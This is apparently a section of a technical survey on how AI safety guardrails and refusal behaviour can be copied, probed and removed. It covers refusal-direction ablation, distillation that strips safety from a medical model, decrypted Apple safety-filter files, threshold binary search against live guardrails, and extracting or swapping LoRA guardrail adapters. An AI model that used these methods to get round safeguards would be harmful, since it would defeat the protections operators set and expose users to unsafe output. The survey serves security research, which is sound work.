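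In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining models' mistakes (harmful prompts they answered and harmless prompts they refused). At the last token of the user's instruction, hidden states grouped by harmfulness, so those for harmful prompts the model answered resembled those for harmful prompts it refused. A chat system adds a few fixed tokens after the instruction, and at the last of these, hidden states grouped by whether the model refused.

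In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the grouping by refusal was already visible in early layers, while in Llama 2 it appeared only in later ones. This gives the hypothesis some support, because Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also read the last position. In some models, a copy built from early layers may be picking up signals of refusal as well as harm.

### Removing the signal

A more direct test is to remove the information from a layer and see whether the model still leans towards refusing. Foo and Lee (2026) did this with models that accept speech in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. The results are also relevant to text chatbots, because these models are built on ordinary text models and, in the main one, Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction calculated from text prompts had 99% of the effect of one calculated from speech.

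At each layer, they subtracted the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The difference gives a direction, and they removed each hidden state's component along it. They then measured

G = ln(P_refuse / P_comply),

where P_refuse is the total probability of first tokens that typically open a refusal, and P_comply is the total for those that open an answer.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 28 layers, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts could be read almost perfectly at layer 8. Removing it there lowered G by 0.10, cutting the odds that a reply opens with a refusal by about a tenth. Removing it at layer 16 lowered G by 7.10, cutting those odds about 1,200-fold. The effect peaked at layer 17, about 60% of the way through the network.

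The early layers may still contribute. When Foo and Lee removed the corresponding directions from layers 8 to 15 together, G fell by 6.01. Later layers may be able to compensate for losing the signal at one layer but not at eight. However, layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so the joint result doesn't show how much the earlier layers matter.

The size of the effect also depends on the harmless prompts used for comparison. The main experiment took these prompts from templates. With more natural ones, the drop was only 1.79 at layer 16 and 0.03 at layer 8, so the contrast between the layers remained.

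Other kinds of experiments also suggest that refusals depend mainly on layers after the early ones. In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers transplanted weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without that training. Refusals transferred mostly with the feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) in the middle of the network. Transplanting more of these blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so the decision doesn't divide neatly into parts that can be extracted one by one. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) reports that, in models that read images, changing early layers affected refusals only modestly, while changing later layers affected them much more.

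Probes for properties other than refusal can also detect information that the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a truthfulness probe whose most closely aligned features were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour.

This work suggests that a copy made from the first 20% of a model mainly detects harmful-looking prompts, while one made from half or more is more likely to include the model's own refusal decision.

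A model's first token can apparently suggest compliance even when the full answer isn't harmful. Removing the signal turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's, although G fell by a similar amount in all three models.

### A medical model copied through its answers

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested what happens to refusals when someone copies a model with only API access. They sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and used 25,000 of the answers to train a LoRA adapter on Llama 3 8B. Training took 16 hours on one GPU, and they put the cost at about $12.

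The questions came from medical exams and similar collections, and the training data contained no refusals. The researchers then gave 50 harmful medical prompts to the target, the copy and the untuned Llama model, and had Llama Guard label the replies.

| Model | Substantive answers | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (target) | 14% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B before training | 78% | 46% |
| Copy | 94% | 86% |

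On a larger set of 5,000 generated prompts, the copy gave unsafe replies 65% of the time, compared with 49% for the target it imitated and 48% for the untuned model it started from.

The target was a poor example of a safe model, though. It was scored as giving substantive answers to only 7 of the 50 prompts but unsafe replies to 33, so at least 26 replies counted as both declining and unsafe. One of the two measures probably misjudged many of them.

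The copy picked up some of the target's behaviour. Llama Guard gave the two models' replies the same verdict on 40 of the 50 prompts. The copy had exactly ten more unsafe replies than the target, so on all ten remaining prompts only the copy's reply was unsafe. The copy therefore matched the target on all 33 prompts where the target's reply was unsafe, but on only 7 of the 17 where it was safe.

Jahan and Sun conclude that medical ability transfers while safety doesn't, but the first claim has less support. On harmless questions, the copy's answers were less similar in meaning to the target's than the untuned model's were (BERTScore 0.42 versus 0.50). The copy scored slightly higher than the untuned model on a second measure (0.35 versus 0.32). Neither measure tests whether the medical answers were correct.

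The experiment also can't show that imitating Meditron caused the loss of safety. Training Llama on the same questions with answers from another source might have made it just as willing to answer harmful prompts.

### Safety copied along with the answers

Training a copy on the target chatbot's replies can make the copy safer if the prompts concern safety. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested this in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* using LoRD, a method meant for copying commercial chatbots. The copy writes two replies to each prompt. Training on the target's reply makes one of these more likely relative to the other, and LoRD reinforces that one as the better reply.

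The experiments started from Llama 3 8B and used prompts from two safety datasets, DiaSafety and SafeRLHF. On SafeRLHF, the average toxicity score of the model's replies fell from 7.92 to 4.87 with ordinary training on the target's replies, and to 3.55 with LoRD. On DiaSafety, it fell to 8.31 with ordinary training and 6.45 with LoRD. (The paper prints the starting value as 1420, probably a misprint for 14.20.) However, the LoRD-trained model scored slightly worse than the original Llama 3 8B on profanity and severe toxicity on SafeRLHF.

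These results show that a copy can become less toxic by learning from a target's replies, but not that it refuses the same prompts. The scores came from Perspective API, which rates how abusive a text is, so a politely worded set of dangerous instructions could score as well as a refusal. Liang and colleagues give no scores for the target on these datasets, so the remaining gap between the copy and the target is unknown.

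### When does a copy inherit refusals?

The two studies used different models and measures, but the difference in their training data probably explains much of the contrast. A copy can learn to refuse prompts similar to those the target refused if the data include those refusals. If the target answered every recorded prompt, the copy has no examples of refusal to learn from, and training it on those answers can make it answer harmful prompts as well.

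Someone copying a chatbot can therefore unintentionally leave out its refusals. Ordinary medical questions rarely trigger refusals. A program that discards failed API calls also discards the prompts an external filter blocked, and removing short or unhelpful replies from the data would remove most of the remaining refusals. The copy then keeps only whatever caution its starting model had, and the medical experiment suggests that training can weaken even that.

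To reproduce a particular target's refusal boundary, a copier needs, in addition to ordinary refusals, harmless prompts that the target refuses, borderline prompts that it answers, and a way to exclude refusals that came from a separate filter. A few hundred refusals of plainly dangerous requests would only teach the copy to decline such requests, which many open chat models already do.

Someone who wants a medical model without restrictions can leave the refusals out of the training data. For reconnaissance, the copier could instead discard the medical answers, label each query by whether the target refused, and train an ordinary classifier on the queries and labels.

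Researchers could separate these effects with a fairly cheap experiment. They would train three copies of the same starting model: one on the target's replies, including refusals, one on the same number of the target's replies without refusals, and one on answers from another source. Testing all three on medical questions with known answers, and on prompts that the target sometimes refuses, would show how much of the ability and how much of the refusal behaviour came from the target.

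## What can users read from classifier files stored on their own devices?

A user who has a classifier's complete files already has a copy and doesn't need to train one. The copy gives the same label as the target on every input if the version, threshold and text preprocessing are also the same. In the documented cases, users have read plaintext filter files and decrypted others with a key stored on the device. The files they recovered were often incomplete, though, and a missing part can matter as much as the weights.

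### What possession of the weights gives

Users can query a classifier file stored on their own device without limit, and the operator has no log of what they tried. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) ran 82,085 predictions on model files taken from Apple's operating systems without sending Apple any queries.

The holder also sees the exact score, even if the product shows only whether it blocked.

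A user who holds the weights can also compute gradients, which measure how fast the score changes with each number in the input. For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1) in the earlier example, the gradient of the total is (2, −1). An outsider with score access needed three queries to work that out, but the holder can get the values for any number of features from one calculation that runs backwards through the network. With text, the gradient applies to the vectors that represent the tokens, so it is only a guide to which words the score depends on.

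Model files made for phones usually support only the forward calculation, from input to score, but this is a modest obstacle. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI on mobile devices, describes a tool called REOM that converts such files back into a form that supports gradients. Another tool, TIM, also rebuilds the app's code for preparing inputs and interpreting outputs.

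Sometimes the threshold is stored on the device too. Apple's filter for US English text messages sorts them into promotional and transactional, and Agyemang and colleagues found a settings file next to it with a promotional threshold of 0.85. The file's lists for text-matching rules are empty, so no such rules add to the model's decision. This spam filter has the same parts as a safety classifier, though it doesn't guard a language model.

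Even with the weights and the threshold, the researchers could not reproduce the US English filter's scores. Its network takes a table of 512 positions with 256 numbers each, and they never found the component that turns a message into that table. They had to make up a vector for each character, so their tests describe only the network, rather than the complete filter on people's phones. The Indian English version takes plain text, so it did not have this problem. The main Brazilian Portuguese version at first failed to load on their test device because it needs a separate file that the device had not yet downloaded.

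### When the guardrail model is public

Developers of open guardrail models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma publish the weights. An operator who uses one of these models can still hide the threshold, the policy text that the model receives with each prompt, and any later fine-tuning.

Keeping the threshold secret offers little protection, because it is a single number. A user who has the classifier file can score 1,000 texts on their own device, sort them by score and run a binary search on the live system. About ten queries narrow the threshold down to the gap between two neighbouring scores. The user must be able to tell the guardrail's blocks from the chatbot's own refusals, and the search fails if the operator has altered the live version of the model.

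Private policy text is harder to recover than a number, because possible wordings have no order that would allow a binary search. A copier can guess a wording, run the public model with it and compare the labels with those of the live system. Several wordings may match equally well, but a copier who only wants to predict the system's decisions can use any wording that keeps giving the right labels.

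Fine-tuning hides the most because it changes the weights. The copier can start from the parent model but has to use query answers to learn how the fine-tuned model differs from it.

### Prompts and rules from Apple's systems

Apple stores some of its content filters on its customers' devices. Trail of Bits' *Understanding Apple’s On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* describes a language model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on the device, with adapters of tens of megabytes each for particular tasks. Apple's report on these models, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), lists content filtering among the safeguards.

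In August 2024 a Reddit user found what looked like the system's prompts in a folder of a macOS beta. *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* (Willison, 2024) reproduces some of them, including one that appears to belong to a safety filter for image generation. The prompt instructs a language model to label an image request as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, to list which of twelve named categories it violates.

Readers of that prompt learned the filter's categories without querying it, but the prompt doesn't define them, so readers couldn't tell exactly what the model would place in each. Willison adds that Apple may combine such prompts with adapters trained for them. Someone trying to reproduce the filter's decisions would have needed the prompt, the right model and any matching adapter. The prompt also came from a beta, and Apple may have changed it before release.

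In 2025 a researcher using the name BlueFalconHD published a repository of decrypted "safety override" files for Apple's generative models. According to SourcePulse's summary of the repository, *apple_generative_model_safety_decrypted*, the researcher got the decryption key by attaching a debugger (a tool for inspecting running programs) to the system process that handles the safety checks.

The files contain explicit rules, sorted by region and language. Some reject a text outright, some remove material, and some reject any text that fits a pattern. Not all the rules concern safety. Hacker News commenter trebligdivad noticed that one file combined rules for avoiding the subject of death with rules for capitalising Apple's brand names correctly.

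A list like this is easier to use than a set of weights because a person can read it. A reader can tell without running anything that a text matching a rejection rule will be rejected, but the list doesn't show what a model-based filter would decide about text that matches no rule. The published files date from June 2025, and Apple can replace them in an update.

### Readable weights in Apple's model files

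Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 files in Apple's Core ML format from six system images and two devices, one of them virtual. They found readable parameters in 368 of the files and no encryption in any format their software recognised. More than half of the files came from system images that Apple distributes publicly, so anyone could read those without breaking into a phone.

The count of 368 is approximate and includes copies of the same model for different devices. The software sampled each weight file and accepted it if the bytes decoded to plausible numbers. Of the 281 weight files it accepted, 43 passed only on samples in which every number was the same. But a small sample can also miss readable weights elsewhere in a file.

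Reading a filter on one device matters mainly because other devices run the same filter. The Indian English message filter was byte-for-byte identical on the iPhone and iPad systems and the virtual test device. Anyone who runs a copy, including a spammer, can therefore tell how it would label a message on another phone with the same version.

Apple protects these files against alteration. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) reproduces Mac startup logs that show the system checking 23 disk images, mainly for Apple Intelligence, before making their contents available. A valid signature proves that the contents came from Apple and are unchanged, but it doesn't hide them. The sealed system volume, which holds many other models, likewise prevents lasting changes but leaves the files readable.

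It is unclear whether Apple wanted to keep the weights secret. Agyemang and colleagues reported a crash and two leaks of internal metadata, and Apple replied that none of these crossed a security boundary. The researchers did not report that the weights were readable, so Apple's reply doesn't cover that.

### How many mobile apps protect their models?

Evidence from other companies' apps is older but covers far more apps. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning models on the phone. The study counted a model as protected only if its developer had encrypted it.

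To detect encryption, the researchers measured each file's entropy, a measure from 0 to 8 of how random its bytes look. Encrypted files score close to 8, while ordinary model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) and 4,254 of the 6,522 models (65%) had no protection. Protection was least common on Google Play, where only 26% of the apps with models encrypted them.

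They then tried to recover the encrypted models from 82 apps, using ordinary inspection tools on their own phones. In 53 of these apps they never got the model to run, often for reasons unrelated to its protection. Some Chinese banking apps, for example, required a local bank account. In the 29 apps where the model did run, they recovered it from 18, or 62%. (The paper prints 66%, and later work such as *NeuroDeX* (2025) repeats that figure.)

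Those 18 models were used in 347 apps, because many developers license the same model from a specialist supplier. One encrypted model, which checks that a camera is looking at a live person, appeared in 81 apps, so someone who wanted to extract it only had to defeat the protection in the weakest of them.

More recent studies found that outsiders could also run many extracted models. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, reports that one project extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. It describes DeMistify, a tool that automatically writes the code needed to run an extracted model.

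| Material examined | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,468 Android apps with models on the phone | 602 stored them without encryption |
| 29 apps whose encrypted models ran during the test | Researchers recovered models from 18 |
| 1,511 popular apps, with DeMistify | Researchers reused models from 1,250 |
| 244 models compiled into programs | Researchers converted 92.6% back |

The reason encryption failed in these cases also applies to safety classifiers, because a text classifier has to be in readable form to run, just as a face detector does. The results don't give a failure rate for safety classifiers, though, since most of the models recovered from memory in 2020 handled faces, identity cards and photographs. Sun and colleagues also chose the Chinese apps for popularity and variety, so 18 out of 29 isn't a failure rate for encrypted models in general.

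### Encryption and the key on the device

Encryption at rest makes the classifier file on a phone unreadable without a key, which stops someone who only downloads the app and unpacks it. But to run the classifier, the phone needs the key and must hold the decrypted weights in memory. The phone's owner can inspect the key and the weights if the operating system gives them enough access.

Users could read Apple's override files by obtaining the key, but the Android models were exposed mostly because their decrypted weights stayed in memory. For 12 of the 15 models that Sun and colleagues list in detail, the weights were still there when the app was about to release that part of memory. Erasing them sooner would shorten the exposure but not end it, since the weights have to be readable at least while the model is in use.

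One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the package again, but the researchers still found the decrypted models in memory. The developer of a malware detector left the model readable but encrypted the description of its inputs, more than a thousand app features, so that a thief wouldn't know what inputs to give it. The detector had to decrypt that description to use it, and the researchers read it then.

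Encrypting a small classifier would add little to its loading time. The Indian English message filter takes up 1.42 MiB, so decrypting it at one gigabyte per second would take about 1.5 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice, since Agyemang and colleagues measured first loading times of 21 to 384 milliseconds for three of Apple's message models. A language model with 3 billion parameters, stored at the 3.5 bits per parameter that Trail of Bits reports for Apple's, takes up about 1.3 gigabytes and would take about 1.3 seconds to decrypt at the same speed.

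### Obfuscation and compilation

Obfuscation rewrites a model to make it harder for people and analysis tools to understand. Huang and colleagues describe ModelObfuscator, a tool that renames parts of the network, hides its parameters, disguises its structure, and inserts extra layers and shortcuts. A later study found that models protected this way were still vulnerable.

Obfuscation has a basic limitation: an obfuscated classifier must give the same answers as the original, or the product stops working properly. Someone who wants to predict what the classifier will block can therefore run it without understanding it. Sun and colleagues didn't count obfuscation as protection because an obfuscated model can be reused in the same way. Obfuscation can still slow down someone who wants gradients or wants to study how the classifier works internally.

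Compilation has a similar effect, usually as a by-product of making the model faster. The compiler turns the network into a program and may merge several layers into one step, so the original structure is no longer visible. According to the review, the tool REDLC learned to recognise the operations in such programs and converted 92.6% of 244 models back into an editable form. *NeuroDeX* presents a similar tool intended for a wider range of compiled models.

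Apple's compiled format did little to stop researchers from using the models. Apple's public desktop tools can't open these files because one component is missing, but Agyemang and colleagues wrote software that made 155 of 855 compiled models usable in those tools. Another 566 worked with the standard runtime without conversion. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that the converted models gave the same outputs as on the device.

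### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that keeps its computation and memory separate from the rest of the device, including the operating system. The vendor can send an encrypted classifier into it, and, unlike with ordinary encryption, the decrypted weights never appear in memory that the owner can read. The owner can still attack the classifier by submitting texts and observing the labels. No operator is there to count these queries, so the protected program would have to count them itself.

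Sun and colleagues considered it unworkable to run whole models inside a TEE, because programs there can't easily or efficiently use the phone's graphics processor. They found that 797 of the 1,468 apps (54%) used that processor to speed up their models.

That objection is weaker for a small text classifier. On the virtual test device, Apple's Indian English filter took 13.1 milliseconds to process an ordinary message, and steps on the main processor accounted for 92.4% of that time. Even if a TEE made the filter ten times slower, it would label a message in about an eighth of a second, which is fast enough to sort incoming texts. The filter also has only 1.42 MiB of weights to protect.

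A guardrail model with billions of parameters is harder to keep in protected memory. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion, which take up 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format and 4 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. All the parameters would have to fit there or be moved in and out, and the model would have to run without the graphics processor it depends on for speed.

Some designs therefore protect only part of the model, such as a small adapter, and leave the rest on faster, ordinary hardware. If the unprotected part contains private weights, the designer has to disguise them. Huang and colleagues describe an attack called ArrowMatch that defeats lightweight disguises. It compares the directions of the disguised weights with those of a public pretrained model and matches the closest ones. This can work because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the private weights still point in nearly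 the same directions as the public ones.

Isolation also doesn't prevent every kind of leak. Researchers have inferred a model's architecture from a phone's power consumption, and its types of operation and some of its weights from how it used the processor's cache. The survey treats such attacks as practical mainly for people working on their own devices. Someone who knows the architecture still doesn't know the decision boundary, so these leaks are much less useful than readable memory for predicting blocks.

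### Keeping the classifier on a server

The surest way to keep users from reading a classifier's files is to run the classifier on the operator's server. Users can then only query it, and the operator can count, limit and record those queries.

If a chatbot already runs on a server, checking prompts there doesn't reduce privacy or require any extra connectivity, because the operator receives every prompt anyway. Server-side checking makes much less sense for a model that runs on a phone. The phone would have to send each prompt to the server, so the app would stop working offline and the user's text would leave the device, which would defeat much of the purpose of running the model locally.

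App developers have often put security-critical models on the phone. Sun and colleagues found 872 apps that used an on-device model to check for a live person, but no security-critical uses among the 1,341 apps that used remote models. They searched only for the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Baidu, so they would have missed a bank that ran such checks on its own server.

An operator can also run a small classifier on the phone to settle clear cases and send the rest to a server. The phone's owner could then recover the small classifier and both of its thresholds, but not the server's verdicts. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the first stage referred only about 8% of inputs, so with a similar split the owner could predict the outcome for the other 92% or so. The outcomes still hidden would be those of the uncertain cases, which someone looking for gaps in the filter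 most needs to predict.

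## What changes when the guardrail is an adapter on a shared, frozen base model?

An adapter makes a guardrail easier to copy for anyone who has the base model, because they only have to learn a small change to a model they already hold. In one experiment with a movie-review classifier, a copy made using the target's scores for 544 texts agreed with the target on 97.8% of test inputs. No comparable measurement exists for a safety classifier. Adapters also help operators, because they are easy to replace and small enough to keep in protected hardware.

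### How LoRA changes a model

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, and a matrix W₀ turns a vector x into W₀x. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The adapter's rank, r, is usually between 4 and 32 in the work described here. For d = k = 3 and r = 1, B could be the column (1, 0, 2) and A the row (2, −1, 0). Their product has the rows (2, −1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (4, −2, 0), which are all multiples of A. For larger r, each row of the change is a sum of multiples of the r rows of A.

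### Guardrails built on a frozen base

In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to adapt Llama Guard to Nvidia's own list of safety categories, training rank-16 adapters on 11,000 labelled samples. Annotators could mark a text as "Needs Caution" when it was neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. The researchers trained one adapter, Defensive, to treat these texts as unsafe and another, Permissive, to treat them as safe.

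The same base therefore gave two filters with different boundaries. Defensive had the higher F1 score on Nvidia's test set (0.85 versus 0.76), and Permissive had the higher score on OpenAI's moderation data (0.77 versus 0.68). Their areas under the precision-recall curve, which don't depend on the threshold, were within 0.004 of each other on all three test sets. This is consistent with the two filters ranking texts in much the same order and differing mainly in the threshold for flagging them. If so, someone who had copied one filter could get close to the other by moving the threshold. Choi and colleagues still list both among existing guardrails in 2026.

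The AEGIS models run separately from the chatbot they protect. In *LoRA-Guard*, Elesedy, Esperanca and colleagues (2024) instead used the chatbot's own model as the frozen base. The adapter runs on a separate moderation path, so the chatbot's answers stay the same. They report 100 to 1,000 times fewer added parameters than existing guardrails, which matters on a phone that has to hold both the chatbot and the guardrail.

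Sharing weights saves memory but not necessarily computation. A LoRA adapter changes the vectors in every layer after the first one it touches, so the guardrail can't reuse the vectors the chatbot has already computed. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes Apple's solution, which uses adapters that read the base model's vectors without altering them. The simplest is a linear probe, and the most elaborate is a small transformer that runs beside the base model and takes in vectors from every layer.

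The table gives results for one base model, Qwen2.5-7B. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random bad example above a random good one.

| Guardrail | Extra computation | AUC, unsafe prompts | AUC, unsafe answers | AUC, hallucinated summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Under 1% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Side network | Under 1% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LoRA on the whole base | 100% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

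On this base, the linear probe did as well as LoRA on unsafe prompts, but it is much easier to recover from its scores. On Gemma 2 9B, LoRA was clearly better (0.94 versus 0.88).

Newer designs mostly follow one of these patterns. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes ShieldHead and SingProbe, which read the protected model's own activations, as do the probes that Google and Anthropic use. *Gamma-Guard*, by Lv, Zhao and colleagues, inserts small adapters into a guardrail model to make it harder to jailbreak. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for classifying unsafe prompts, so researchers are still working on LoRA guardrails.

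### Counting the unknowns

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. Rank-16 LoRA describes the change to it with 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers. An adapter on two such matrices in each of 32 layers has

2 × 32 × 131,072 = 8,388,608

weights, about 0.1% of a model with 8 billion. A linear probe on 4,096 features has only 4,097.

If the base is public, the copier can download the other 99.9% of the weights. The copy then starts with whatever the base already knows about language and harm, and training only has to find the small change the adapter makes. The operator's own training set gives a rough idea of how many labels this takes. Ghosh and colleagues trained an adapter on 11,000 labelled samples, so a copier who had the finished filter label 11,000 suitable texts would have about as much to learn from. This estimate is inferred from the size of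 the training set, and nobody has measured it for AEGIS. The copier's labels might even be better, because Nvidia's annotators agreed with each other only about 74% of the time, whereas a deployed filter applies one rule.

Recovering the weights themselves would take far more labels. At about ten labels per weight, the earlier estimate for a linear classifier, 8.4 million weights would need about 84 million labels, compared with about 41,000 for the linear probe.

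### Why the adapter's weights resist equation solving

Solving linear equations, which recovers a linear probe from its scores, doesn't work on a LoRA adapter, because the adapter's weights multiply one another.

Suppose a network has two layers that each multiply a number, the first by 2 and the second by 3. Adapters add ba to the first and dc to the second, so an input of 1 gives

(2 + ba)(3 + dc).

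Consider a network that multiplies its input by two frozen weights, 2 and 3, with an adapter that adds an unknown number to each. If an input of 1 gives an output of 20, the adapter might have added 2 and 2, since 4 × 5 = 20, or 3 and 1, since 5 × 4 = 20. More inputs don't help because the whole network multiplies each one by 20. A real model has nonlinear steps between the layers, so different inputs give different information, but the equations contain products of many unknowns inside exponentials. Copiers therefore adjust a trial adapter step by step until its outputs match, with no guarantee of reaching the original.

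The copier can't see the inputs and outputs of a single adapted matrix through an API. If the copier could, recovering BA would be easy. Subtracting W₀x from the output leaves (BA)x, which is linear in the entries of BA, so 4,096 independent vectors x would determine all of them.

Even then the copier would learn only the product BA. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the product unchanged, and so does a more general swap. For any invertible matrix M with r rows and r columns,

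(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA.

At rank 16, M has 256 entries, so only 130,816 of the 131,072 numbers for each matrix make any difference to the model. The copier doesn't need to recover the other 256, because the model's output depends only on the product of B and A. Two adapter files can therefore contain completely different numbers and behave identically, so anyone comparing adapters has to multiply B and A first. Queries may reveal less than the whole product, since some parts of it may hardly affect the label.

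### Copying adapted text classifiers from labels

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Last One Standing*, copied text classifiers of a kind that people might build cheaply on a public model. They built the classifiers from GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA in three ways: with LoRA, with a soft prompt (trained vectors placed before the input), and with a few worked examples in the prompt. The classifiers sorted texts by topic, question type or sentiment. The copier knew the base model, saw only the classifier's labels, and trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on them.

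On DBPedia, a task with 14 topics, 1,000 queries produced copies that agreed with the target on more than 80% of texts for all three base models. Querying with texts written by GPT-3.5, instead of the target's kind of data, usually gave only slightly worse results, and sometimes better ones on two tasks.

Targets adapted in the other two ways were also easy to copy, so this evidence doesn't suggest that LoRA is especially vulnerable. The experiment included no copier who guessed the wrong base model, so it doesn't show how much knowing the base helped.

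### What is it worth to know the base?

*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tested copiers whose base model differed from the target's, using image classifiers. Each target was a vision transformer (a transformer that processes images) with a rank-4 adapter. The copier knew the class names, used a language model to write picture descriptions for them, and used an image generator to make the pictures. The main version of the attack used its 10,000 queries on pictures that the copy classified with low confidence or put in a different class from the one described.

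| Pictures | Target's accuracy | Copy on the same base | Copy on another base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.1% | 73.2% | 50.1% |
| Everyday objects | 94.5% | 89.3% | 65.0% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5% | 82.6% | 65.1% |
| Food | 91.1% | 80.6% | 44.5% |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 87.5% | 61.2% |

The best copy on the target's own base model had a success rate of 96.60%, and the best on a different base had 76.09%, although the abstract gives the rate as up to 96.60% "even in cross-backbone scenarios". Both percentages are the copy's accuracy divided by the target's, so they don't measure fidelity, which is how often the two models agree. For indoor scenes, where the 96.60% was measured, the two accuracies are consistent with agreement anywhere from 68% to 97%.

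The table probably overstates the value of knowing the base. The target's base was trained on a large labelled collection of images and the alternative on a smaller one without using labels, so some of the drop may reflect a weaker starting model. A fairer test would give the copier a different base of similar quality.

In another test, Wang and colleagues trained a copy on the alternative base using the target's own training pictures, which is about as favourable as conditions get for an attacker. The copy matched the target more closely on ordinary test pictures than on unrelated pictures from the web. They attribute this gap to the difference between the bases, but they did not test a same-base copy for comparison. If the same holds for text, a guardrail copied onto the wrong base could match the original well on ordinary prompts but poorly on the unusual ones that matter for reconnaissance.

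Hiding the scores protected the model somewhat. In a simpler version of the attack, which used randomly chosen pictures, the copy's accuracy on birds fell from 75.35% with scores to 67.00% with labels alone on the same base. On another base, the effect varied, and for everyday objects the copy trained on labels alone was about five points more accurate than the one trained on scores.

### What scores and hidden states give away

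*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement directly. In its setting, a company trains its adapter on a customer's private data using a cryptographic protocol. Existing protocols hide the data from the company but show the customer either raw scores or hidden states computed with the adapter, depending on the protocol. The customer, who knows the base model and the adapter's size and position, fits an adapter of the same shape to these outputs.

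The targets were rank-4 adapters on the last eight layers of RoBERTa-large, a language model much smaller than current chatbots. The table shows how often each copy agreed with the target on test inputs.

| What the copier used | Movie reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own labelled examples | 90.6% | 92.2% | 89.8% | 72.4% |
| Scores for 32 texts | 93.2% | 93.8% | 90.0% | 66.7% |
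| Scores for 544 texts | 97.8% | 98.3% | 95.3% | 87.8% |
| Hidden states for 32 texts | 99.2% | 99.5% | 98.6% | 93.0% |

(In the entailment task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.)

The row for 544 texts is closest to the situation of an API customer who can see scores. The copier's own model, trained on 16 examples per class without the target's answers, already agreed with the movie-review classifier 90.6% of the time. Access to the target's scores cut disagreement from 9.4% to 2.2%. In a third protocol, the copier sees scores from randomly altered versions of the adapter instead of from the adapter itself, and agreement was 94.3% with 544 texts per step.

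There were far too few scores to determine the adapter's weights. With two scores per text, the movie-review copier had 1,088 numbers to fit an adapter with 131,072 weights, so many adapters would have matched the scores. The copy still gave the same label as the target almost every time.

Queries were most useful on entailment, where the copier's own examples were a poor substitute for the target. There, 544 scored texts raised agreement by 15.4 points, compared with 7.2 for movie reviews. Likewise, queries may help less against a guardrail with an ordinary policy, which a copier could already approximate well using public safety data, than against one with unusual private categories.

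These three studies tested classifiers of topics, sentiment, sentence pairs and pictures, not guardrails. No class in those tasks is as rare as a block in ordinary traffic, and none of the figures measures agreement between copy and target near a threshold. The results support the general claim that a known base and a small adapter make a model easier to copy, but they don't show how many queries it would take to copy a particular guardrail.

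### A small file to copy, remove or swap

In a 16-bit format, the adapter with 8.4 million weights is about 17 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for its base. If the base is public or already on the device, someone who gets the adapter file has the whole classifier. Merging the adapter into the base before shipping the model doesn't hide the adapter, because anyone with the original base can subtract its weights W₀ from the merged weights W and recover the adapter's update BA, apart from rounding errors.

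A guardrail stored in a separate file is also easier to remove than refusals trained into the chatbot's own weights, which have no file to delete. Elesedy and colleagues designed their adapter so that the chatbot works normally without it, and Apple's adapters also leave the base model's computation unchanged. Someone who controls the device could therefore remove the guardrail without damaging the chatbot. They could also replace it with an adapter of the same shape that allows everything. Signature checks like those on Apple's model files prevent this substitution unless the owner can get around the operating system. An owner who can disable the guardrail has little reason to copy it, except to learn how the same guardrail behaves on other people's devices or on a server.

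The adapter file may also reveal what its maker trained it to do. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) examines 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B without running them. It measures properties of the product BA in each layer, such as its size and how evenly its effect spreads over directions. A simple classifier trained on these measurements separated adapters trained to prefer harmful answers from adapters trained to prefer unhelpful ones, with an AUC of 1.00.

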